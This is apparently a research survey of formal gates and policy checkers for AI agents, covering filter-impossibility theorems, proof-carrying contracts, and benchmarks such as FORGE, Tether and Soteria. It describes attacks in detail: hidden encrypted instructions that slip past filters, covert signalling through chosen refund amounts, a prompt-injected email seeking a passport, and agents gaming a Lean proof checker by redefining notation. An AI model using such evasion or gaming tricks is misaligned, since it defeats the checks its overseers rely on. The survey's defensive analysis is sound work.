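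In the puzzle, the solver receives a number r and a large number n, the product of two secret primes, and must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without the primes, the best known method is to start with r and then, t times in a row, square the current number and take the remainder modulo n. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result. Someone who knows the primes p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation fast.

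The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker feeds these bits to a program that normally uses random bits to choose the words of ordinary prompts, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues construct the target model to recover the bits from the choice of words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without time for t squarings can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

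A second theorem covers filters that read outputs. For any model, there is a modified version whose outputs are harmful under some measure of harm, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues concede that their models may look contrived, so the theorems don't show that filters fail on the models people use today. They conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety, which is more than they proved. They also observe that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine, and a gate on typed actions is such a case. If a model decodes a hidden instruction and requests a refund of 10,000 dollars, the refund gate compares the amount with its 500-dollar limit and blocks the request. This check doesn't depend on detecting the instruction, so encrypting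 the instruction can't get the refund through.

This protection does not cover rules that depend on what a text means. A gate that checks only an email's recipient does not stop a hidden message in the body. An agent can also hide messages in numbers. If it can choose among 64 permitted refund amounts, it can signal six bits with each refund.

### Rice's theorem and programs designed for proof

Another objection comes from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to the property "This agent stays within its refund limit".

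No test can determine, for every agent, whether it will exceed a refund limit of 500 dollars. For any program Q, we can build an agent that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, refunds 501 dollars. This agent exceeds its limit exactly when Q halts, so a test that gave the right answer for every agent would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses a construction of this kind, which it credits to Alfonseca and colleagues.

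This rules out a general test, but it's still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Suppose the same agent is behind the refund gate. Even if nobody knows whether Q halts, the agent and gate together stay within the limit, because the gate refuses the 501-dollar refund if Q does halt. The proof works because engineers chose a gate that is easy to reason about and could discard any design they couldn't prove safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) draws a similar distinction. No fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour above a certain complexity, but a checker can still verify a proof supplied with a particular case.

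Undecidability returns if the language for writing rules is too powerful. Ray shows that if rules can raise, lower and test two counters, no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it would ever refuse anything, so no tool could reliably detect vacuous specifications. The question becomes decidable, though possibly slow to answer, if counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Spending caps and bans after revocation can be written within these limits.

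### Does every safe system have a proof?

Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, has argued that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. He appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A "model" here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true, including structures their author did not have in mind.

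The theorem is correct, but a statement can be true without being true in every model. The usual axioms of arithmetic have unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A program that never misbehaves at any ordinary step may still misbehave at an extra step in an unintended model. Its safety then doesn't hold in every model, so the axioms can't prove it.

For example, a program could search through all possible proofs from these axioms and make a forbidden payment if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never pays. But proving this from the same axioms would also prove that they are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Stronger axioms would allow a proof for this program, but the same problem would remain for another one.

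None of this hinders gates much, since nobody needs a gate that searches for contradictions in arithmetic. But the completeness theorem doesn't help much either, because it doesn't limit the length of a proof and can't supply missing axioms about banks or people. Omohundro's more practical advice, to design systems with verification in mind, doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Impossibility claims about general AI

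Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe. They prove that a system with both properties can't match human ability at every task. In the simplest version of the proof, they build a program that runs the system on the question of whether the program itself halts, then loops forever if the answer is yes. A safe system can't answer yes, because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. The program therefore halts, and people who trust the system can work this out even though the system can't give that answer. A gate doesn't need to match human ability, because it can refuse any request that it can't establish is compliant, though this makes it less useful.

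*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues more broadly that no AI can be both truly general and verifiably safe. The argument assumes a system that can run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It also requires a verifier that never errs and quickly reaches a verdict on every such system. Rice's theorem rules out this verifier. A second application of the theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will preserve safety.

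These premises don't apply to a fixed gate. The gate is one short program that doesn't rewrite itself, so proving it correct doesn't require a verifier that works on every program. The agent can rewrite itself any number of times, because theorems like Moon and Varshney's cover every sequence of actions it could issue, provided it can't change the gate's code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem on rewriting doesn't apply when a shield limits the system to a fixed set of self-modifications, and counts the lost capacity for self-improvement as the tradeoff. A gate on outside actions limits what the agent can do to everything else, and doesn't have to limit self-modification.

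Two of the paper's other arguments also do not apply to a gate. The first is that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor. This is plausible for a supervisor that has to predict everything the system will do, but the refund gate only adds two numbers and compares the sum with 500. The second is that a system can behave well on every input a verifier inspects and badly on the rest. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a gate checks every request when it arrives.

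The paper also overreaches in concluding that people can certify lasting safety for a self-modifying system only if it eventually stops changing. A question can be undecidable in general and still easy in particular cases. Suppose "safe" means that a program always returns a number other than 7, and that each rewrite adds 1 to every answer. This meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, since a program that always returns 6 is safe until its next rewrite. But a program that starts by always returning 8 returns 9 after one rewrite, 10 after the next, and so on. It never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that it will always be safe.

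## Contracts that require a proof before each action

The gates described so far apply a fixed rule that someone must prove safe in advance. In another design, the agent must prove that each action is safe before taking it, and the gate only checks the proof. The agent need not be trustworthy, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### From programs to actions

The idea comes from operating systems. A program that needs only certain network packets can select them fastest if its filter runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty filter there can crash the whole machine. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proposed that the filter's author attach a proof that the code obeys a safety policy published by the kernel's designers. The kernel computes a logical formula from the code that, if true, implies the code is safe, and checks that the attached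 proof establishes this formula. If it does, the code can run at full speed with no further checks. Necula's filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones written in an interpreted language designed to be safe.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and Necula doubted that proving programs safe one by one would scale to programs of realistic size.

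Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the idea from programs to physical actions. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a device acts. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. The proof could come from an AI that nobody understands. They call their paper a manifesto and concede that some of the necessary components don't exist yet.

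In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro presents provable contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain. Omohundro recommends provable contracts because liability law works only if victims can find out who harmed them, and advanced AI may be able to hide its origins. Omohundro also acknowledges that writing safety rules for whole disciplines in formal language will take enormous effort.

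In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) work out a much narrower version in detail, for one software agent under one contract. They have also published Lean proofs of their results.

### What the contract contains

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

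- the total committed, including fees, is at most 2,000 euros;
- the passport goes only to the consulate;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency's fee is 300 euros, separate from the travel budget. The family places it in escrow with the gate, a third party that holds the money until the work is done. Ciliberto and colleagues call this gate the Airlock. It also holds the passport and runs the agent in a sandbox, where the agent can reach anything outside only through the contract's tools. These tools rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and settle the contract.

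Formally, a contract has six parts:

K = (Σ, C, View, 𝒯, ctrl, stop)

Σ is the set of possible states, each of which here records spending, disclosures, bookings, ratings, the visa, the time and whether the contract is running. C is the condition that the clauses express. The function View returns the part of the state the agent can see, which in this example is everything except the passport's contents. 𝒯 is the set of tools. The control step, ctrl, is a routine that only the Airlock can run, and stop tests whether the contract is inactive, as it is before it starts and after it closes.

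Each tool comes with a model D of its possible effects. D(i, s, s′) means that if the tool starts in state s with input i, the system may be in state s′ at some moment before the call ends. The model must include intermediate states, such as a payment in progress, and changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as a hotel cancelling a booking while the agent downloads its mail. It must cover every state that can occur, even if it also includes some that never do.

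### What the agent has to prove

Suppose first that the agent can see the whole state s. To call a tool with input i, it must prove that

for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) holds, then C(s′) holds.

This condition has a loophole. Suppose the model of the booking tool covers only nights 1 to 3. If the agent asks for night 9, the model lists no states, so every state it lists satisfies the clauses. The agent could prove this in one line, and the tool might then book a room for 5,000 euros. The empty list satisfied the sorting specification for the same reason.

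Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add a second condition, "enabledness", which requires at least one state s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds. Moon and Varshney fixed a similar problem by requiring their model to have a step for every action. Ciliberto and colleagues instead let a model leave cases out, and the Airlock refuses any call that falls into one of them. Enabledness doesn't catch a model that omits only some of a call's outcomes, so they have to assume that no model does this.

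An agent that sees only part of the state can't rule out some possibilities, and its proof must cover all of them. If it sees the view v, the full obligation is that

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s), the call meets both conditions in s.

Suppose the view showed only that spending was at most 1,500 euros. The agent could prove that a 500-euro booking was safe, but not a 900-euro one, even if it had spent nothing so far. The agent may assume C(s) because the system has kept the clauses true up to that point.

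The state may change during the time it takes to write and check a proof. Each request therefore specifies a number n, and the proof must cover every state that the system could reach within n control steps of the view. The request expires after those n steps. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof but usually makes the statement harder to prove.

The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, as Necula's kernel did. If the agent supplied the statement, it could prove something true but irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents changed the meaning of notation to exploit this kind of weakness in a system that accepted Lean proofs.

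### One accepted call and two rejected ones

The example begins with nothing booked or spent. The agent asks to book the first night at the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros. Suppose that, in the booking tool's model, the call either leaves the records unchanged or adds the booking and 260 euros of spending. The second outcome would break the hotel clause because the Belvedere has no rating, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try for a higher rating, but gets the recorded 5.

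The agent next tries the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and asks to book the first night for 900 euros. The agent's proof has two cases. If the records stay the same, the clauses still hold because they held before. If the booking goes through, spending is 900 euros, which is below 2,000, nobody new has seen the passport, and the only booked hotel has a rating above 7. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

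Later the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, that asks it to send the passport to x@visa.io. The email is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to redirect an agent, and the agent tries to comply. But the model of the sending tool includes a state in which x@visa.io has received the passport. That state violates the disclosure clause, so no proof exists and the passport is not sent. This protection does not depend on the Airlock detecting the attack or having information about the commission.

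### What happens between calls

Some clauses can fail while the agent does nothing. If it has started computing jobs in the cloud, for instance, the bill keeps rising. The Airlock therefore runs the control step repeatedly between calls, and each time the step can wait, correct the problem or close the contract. In the travel example, it closes the contract and refunds the 300 euros if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days have passed.

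The control step must act while there is still room to act. Suppose a contract limits a cloud bill to 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The clause has to reserve 10 euros for the shutdown:

current bill + 2 × 5 ≤ 100.

If checks are 10 minutes apart, the control step may wait for the next one only if the bill is at most 70 euros, because the bill could reach 90 by then and stopping the jobs could bring it to exactly 100. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor uses the same approach for events it can't block.

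The control step also starts the contract. Nobody knows the exact state of the world at signing, so the Airlock first checks that everything is in place, including the escrow. If it isn't, the contract becomes void and the agent can't make any calls.

### The two guarantees

The commitment guarantee is that, from the moment the contract starts until it closes, the clauses hold at every instant, including in the middle of a call. This is true for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues prove it under four assumptions:

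- the checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the tool models, including that of the control step, list every state that can actually occur during a covered call;
- the control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and from any such state it keeps them true;
- the Airlock runs as specified, so that each accepted proof authorises only the exact call it is about, once, and before it expires.

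The proof is by induction on the operations. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. If the next operation is a control step, the clauses still hold by the third assumption. If it is a call, the Airlock has accepted a proof, so by the first assumption every state in the tool's model satisfies the clauses. By the second assumption, the model includes every state that actually occurs, so those states satisfy the clauses too.

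Under the completion guarantee, the contract can end in only three ways: void, because the starting conditions weren't met; settled, after the agent proved that the goal held; or terminated, after the control step found a reason to close it. The goal of the travel contract is a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. The settlement tool's model covers only states in which the goal holds, so enabledness requires the agent to prove the goal before the money is transferred. The Airlock therefore blocks the agent from collecting its fee while the visa is still pending.

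The agency can't collect payment until its agent proves that it has reached the goal, and after that the family can't veto the payment. But nothing guarantees that the agent will reach the goal or find the proof. If the contract has a deadline, the theorem guarantees that settlement or termination begins by then, though the bank may still fail to complete the transfer.

### From the records to the world

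Both guarantees concern the Airlock's records. The family cares about the actual charges on its account, so it needs three further conditions.

Ciliberto and colleagues call the first "fidelity": the records must remain a correct description of the world throughout. For payments, they achieve this by recording each amount before anyone can spend it. To pay for the Aurora, the Airlock first writes 900 euros in its ledger and only then asks the payment provider for, say, a single-use card with a 900-euro limit. For every payment,

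amount charged ≤ card limit ≤ amount in the ledger.

Added together, the charges are at most the ledger total, which the clause keeps to 2,000 euros. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, a hotel could charge a card before the ledger showed the payment. Because the amounts are reserved in advance, the limit also covers charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

The ledger's part of this inequality depends on the Airlock's code, which engineers can verify, and on the provider issuing cards only at the Airlock's request. The rest depends on the provider refusing charges above a card's limit, and the family can't prove that it will.

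Bookings are harder, because an authentic confirmation shows only what the booking service reported. If the hotel cancels later, the confirmation is still authentic even though the family no longer has a room. To release the escrow only if the room is still available, the contract needs a commitment from the hotel to hold the room until a stated time, and it must check that this time has not passed.

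The second condition, "adequacy", is that the world is safe whenever the records satisfy the clauses and correctly describe the world. Once the parties have written down what "safe" means, they can often prove adequacy, as with the sum above, but the proof doesn't show that their definition captures what they want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The formula in their own travel contract has a similar gap, since it requires a room for each night but would accept rooms in three different countries.

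A commenter on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* reports that security proofs in cryptography often turn out to contain errors or to rest on a wrong definition of "secure". For contracts, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using AI "formalizers" to draft clauses and look for outcomes that comply with them but that nobody wants.

The third condition is isolation, which is the same as effect exclusivity. With isolation, the other assumptions can be justified once and reused for every agent, because no agent can do anything that the tools can't. But as with Moon and Varshney's gate, a more capable agent is more likely to find a hole in the sandbox. The sandbox may also have a deliberate hole. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees. The passport's contents stay private only because the agent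 never sees them.

Some of these assumptions will remain unproved in any real deployment. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties list them before signing and agree on who is responsible for each, for instance by making the payment provider liable for charges above its limits. Such liability helps settle who bears a loss but doesn't prevent the loss.

### Is this better than a fixed rule?

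The main advantage that Ciliberto and colleagues claim over policy engines, which decide each request by a fixed rule, is that nobody has to work out in advance which actions are safe. Stating that a car must not crash is much easier than listing every situation in which braking is safe. They also prove that the obligation is the most permissive safe test, meaning that any other safe gate that uses the same models and view approves only calls that meet the obligation. If no program can decide whether calls meet it, every fixed safe rule refuses some calls that do.

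Their travel example makes the advantage look larger than it is. They compare their system with a rule that caps each night at 600 euros. That rule keeps the trip within budget but forbids paying 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the others, a total of 1,900. A rule with a running total, like the one in the refund gate, would also allow those prices. Every proof in the example is simple enough for Lean to find automatically, so for contracts like this one, the Airlock could search for the proofs itself instead of requiring the agent to supply them.

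Proofs from the agent are useful when they are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a clause requires that the traveller can always afford to visit ten remaining cities at the recorded fares. Finding a cheap enough route may take a long search, but the agent can prove that one exists by presenting it, and the Airlock then only has to add up the fares.

However, somebody has to describe everything each tool might do, which may be as hard as listing the safe actions. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules to spread this work across many contracts. A payment module, for example, would come with models and proofs. Combining modules still requires further checks, because a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is under way.

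The agent can't take a safe action unless it finds a proof, so weak proof search makes it less useful without making it less safe. The design therefore depends on AI being good at writing proofs, which is a much more reasonable assumption now than it was in 1997. There is no evidence yet on how the system performs. Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiments on how often agents find proofs in time or how many tasks they complete. They do specify that such a test should measure completed tasks, among other things, so that a gate that refuses every action doesn't count as a success.

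The most doubtful part is the hotel rating. No formula captures whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an "expert", in this case a language model with a fixed prompt that judges photos and reviews. The contract treats its verdict as true. The theorem then guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but this guarantee is only as valuable as the rating. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model. Recording the verdict stops the agent from asking about the same hotel with the same evidence until it gets a high enough rating, but the agent can try again if a new photo counts as new evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues advise the parties to fix what evidence the expert receives and to test the expert on adversarial examples. As with the judges in Ray's analysis, this testing gives a measured error rate instead of a proof.

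### Contracts that only limit resources

A simpler kind of contract requires no proofs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a team that deployed four agents, two of which spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. Each contract in the paper has seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the permitted skills, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. After each action, a monitor adds up the tokens, calls and money the agent has used and halts the agent if it has passed a limit.

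Ye and Tan tested a contract on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without a contract had no token limit and up to six rounds. With the contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%, but this difference could be due to chance.

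The monitor learns how many tokens a call to a language model used only after the call ends, so it can't stop a single call from exceeding the budget. In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A proof-carrying contract would have prevented this, because its clauses must hold during each call as well as after it. If no call can use more than 16,000 tokens, for example, the agent can prove that its next call is safe only if it has used at most 24,000 so far. Without a guaranteed maximum per call, the agent could not prove that any call was safe, and the Airlock would refuse them all.

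## Policy checkers for language-model agents and how they perform in tests

A policy checker is a simpler kind of gate than the Airlock. People write its rules in a separate formal language, so they can change the rules without changing the code that enforces them. Several research groups built such checkers in 2026 and measured how many attacks the checkers stopped and how much useful work the agents still completed.

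### From a tool call to a verdict

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called FORGE, which wraps the function that an agent framework uses to run its tools. When the agent requests a call, the wrapper suspends it and sends the checker the tool's name, its arguments and the user's identity. The checker adds facts about what has happened so far and evaluates the rules. If any rule denies the call, it doesn't run, and the agent receives an explanation. Otherwise, the call runs if at least one rule allows it. If no rule applies, the checker uses a default.

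The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Evaluating such rules on a finite set of facts always ends with exactly one answer, so every call that reaches the checker gets a response. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to reply.

The difficult part is choosing what the rules can refer to. Suppose a coding agent may read any file in its project folder and connect to a code-hosting site. It reads a file that contains passwords, then sends them to the site. Rules that check each call separately would allow this, because reading project files and connecting to the site are both permitted. Banning either would stop a lot of legitimate work.

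The rule therefore has to depend on what the agent has already done. Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a secret would be too strict here. A better rule would deny only the connections that might carry the passwords, which requires the checker to track where data has gone.

Progent (2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. In AgentSpec (2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. Some AgentSpec rules can refer to earlier events, but according to Palumbo and colleagues, neither system can trace data back through an arbitrarily long chain of steps. CaMeL (2025) changes the agent itself so that it plans from the user's request before handling untrusted text and keeps the plan separate from the data. This prevents an instruction hidden in an email from adding a step.

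### FORGE: rules about where data came from

FORGE keeps a graph of everything that has happened. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first may have influenced the second. A language model reads its whole conversation before replying, so each reply depends on every message in that conversation. Rules can follow the arrows backwards:

Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
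Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first two rules mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Two more rules define HasSecret in the same way. The last rule denies any message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and secret data.

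Suppose a user asks for a summary of a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, opens an internal file and tries to email an outsider. The labels from the document and the file both reach the email, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the document, the email would pass. The graph also works across several agents. An agent that has received nothing derived from the document stays untainted, even if it acts after an agent that has.

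Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives correct facts. They argue for this from the design, without a machine-checked proof. The first condition is effect exclusivity for the actions the policy covers, and it fails if, for example, an agent's code writes directly to a network socket instead of using a library that FORGE wraps.

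Their main security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the results of tool calls. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In every row below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Mean time per run |
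|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

The information-flow policy comes from an earlier system, FIDES. It blocks every consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text, so the agent can't do most of the work in an inbox. The provenance policy instead checks the arguments of each action. For example, the recipient of a payment must come from the user's request or a trusted record, and the user must have asked for that kind of action. Agents complete nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the information-flow policy, with about the same security.

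Compared with the reminder alone, the provenance policy still lowers task completion by 21 percentage points, while lowering attack success by 13. The tool filter, which uses a language model to pick the tools a task needs and withholds the rest, lowers attack success by 11 points and completion by only 10. But the filter can't stop an attack that misuses a tool the task needs, so an attacker who knew about it could probably succeed more than 3.1% of the time.

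The benchmark also counts some attacks as successful when the agent only tries to carry them out. Excluding attempts that FORGE blocked, 10 of 4,745 attacks succeeded against the provenance policy with the reminder. All ten tried to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final reply. FORGE checks actions, not replies, so no rule applied.

The same checker, FORGE, raised agents' average success on customer-service tasks. τ²-bench simulates customers of an airline and a shop, each of which has a long written policy. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policies into Datalog and tested three models with and without the checker. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, while mean cost rose by less than 4%. One model did slightly worse on the airline tasks with the checker.

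The difference probably arises because an agent that breaks an airline's rules usually fails the task as well, so a refusal with an explanation gives it a second chance. By contrast, many legitimate AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on text written by other people, which the provenance policy restricts.

In a third test, five agents working together to assess drug side effects needed approval before querying a government database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way, and the mean cost per trial rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents with FORGE. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because FORGE's refusal message told the agent to keep requesting approval until it succeeded, so the approval step was hardly an obstacle. The test does show that agents can follow a procedure.

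### Tether: watching what a command does

A checker at the level of tool calls can't reliably predict what a shell command will do. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by running the command first and then deciding whether to keep its effects.

Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, so any changes stay out of the real files. It records the command's requests to the operating system, and a local proxy holds back outgoing network traffic. Tether uses these records to infer a sequence of abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

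Every file has a label such as Public or Sensitive. Suppose a company's inventory is Sensitive, a status report is Public, and the policy allows uploads of public files only. The agent issues three commands:

1. It uploads the report. The report is Public, so Tether allows this.
2. It copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but the report takes on the label of the inventory and becomes Sensitive.
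3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as the first time. Tether blocks it.

Copying the inventory through ten temporary files wouldn't let the agent get around the policy, since each copy keeps the label. The agent also has a label, which rises when the agent reads sensitive data and is attached to whatever it writes afterwards.

Tether can detect that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the first file, so it treats the data as if it did. This avoids missing a leak but causes false alarms. For example, an agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every secret file on it, and Tether treats all of them as read.

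Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that the 24-rule policy they used in their tests maintains seven invariants, one of which is that secret data never leaves the local network. The theorem holds for every starting state and every finite sequence of abstract actions that the policy allows. The proof is useful because 24 interacting rules are hard to check by eye.

The step from operating-system requests to abstract actions has no such proof. If Tether missed one way of copying a file, the theorem would still be true, but the labels would be wrong. Sistla and colleagues tested this step by running randomly generated chains of file operations and by instructing an AI agent to get past the checker. An early version let 40% of the agent's attacks through, partly because it overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none of the agent's attacks succeeded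 across ten tasks.

The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and raised a false alarm on 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each proposed command. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless ones. When it also received Tether's policy as text, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5%, below Tether's, but the share of harmful runs it caught also fell, to 89.2%.

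Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace and model every action. The test therefore excluded background processes and databases, which Tether can only block outright, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a person or another system to judge the content. They also refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so a policy written for a new workplace would probably do worse at first.

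The loss of usefulness is harder to assess because a replay shows how often Tether would have intervened, but not whether the agent would have found another way to finish. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, which some users would want to know about anyway. Tracing slowed the experiments noticeably, but Sistla and colleagues give no figure for the delay.

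### Soteria: checking a plan before it starts

FORGE and Tether check one step at a time, so they can block a step after the agent has already made the task impossible to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan and checks the whole plan before any tool runs.

A plan is a diagram of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch to take. Dafny checks three things about it: every call must satisfy the tool's precondition, the plan must never get stuck, and every path through it must obey the policy. One airline rule is that an agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Formally,

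for every call c that cancels a booking, there is an earlier call c′ that checks the same booking for flown flights and returns "none".

Suppose the plan looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The plan can reach the cancellation without checking for flown flights, so Dafny rejects it and the agent tries again, up to eight times. To keep plans short, the agent can build them from smaller plans that Dafny has already accepted. With these smaller plans, 65 of 68 plans by one model passed within the retry limit.

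Checking a plan can also help with some liveness properties, which an ordinary gate can't enforce. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can confirm that every path through the plan includes this step.

However, the proof covers only the plan, and the agent may depart from it. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as described. Soteria therefore has a runtime monitor that checks each call against the rules and blocks any violation. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan to find a permitted way to continue.

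He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on the τ²-bench airline and shop tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with many tools. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88.0% of the airline tasks with Soteria, against 56.0% with AgentSpec, the best of four baselines. On the shop tasks, it succeeded on 90.4% with Soteria and 46.5% with no checker, which was the best baseline there. No agent using Soteria broke a rule in any test.

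That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. He and his colleagues also corrected some of the rules while auditing the results. None of the benchmarks includes an attacker, so there is no attack success rate to compare with FORGE's.

The gain in completed tasks is real, but its size depends heavily on the baseline. Without a checker, Opus 4.6 finished only 53.5% of the shop tasks even when violations didn't count against it, often because it handed the customer over to a human instead of acting. In the FORGE study, the older Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% of the shop tasks without a checker. The set-ups differed, and He and colleagues ran their models with low reasoning effort, so Soteria's plans may mostly restore ability that the models show under better conditions. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria's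 advantage over AgentSpec nearly disappeared (50.8% against 48.0%) when He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with fewer planning attempts.

Verifying the plans prevented fewer violations than the runtime monitor did. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 13 times with unverified plans and 10 times with verified ones. Only the runtime monitor reduced the count to zero.

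Soteria costs more than the other systems in conversations, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents instead of 32. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43. But both Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 finished fewer Toolathlon tasks. The share that Opus 4.6 finished, including tasks in which it broke a rule, fell from 30.2% to 18.6%.

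### Missing and forged records

A checker can apply a rule about past events only as reliably as those events are recorded. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules in temporal logic. They wrote five general rules of the form "every risky action must follow an approval", for actions such as deleting data or moving money. The runs came from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from steps that each look harmless.

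The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks by GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, which is far too many for a gate that blocks actions. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn. In these runs, "a payment without an earlier approval" therefore means the same as "a payment", and a list of forbidden words would have worked as well. The problem was in the test runs rather than the logic. Approvals do appear in τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, where the user explicitly gave permission before a change in 52.5% of runs.

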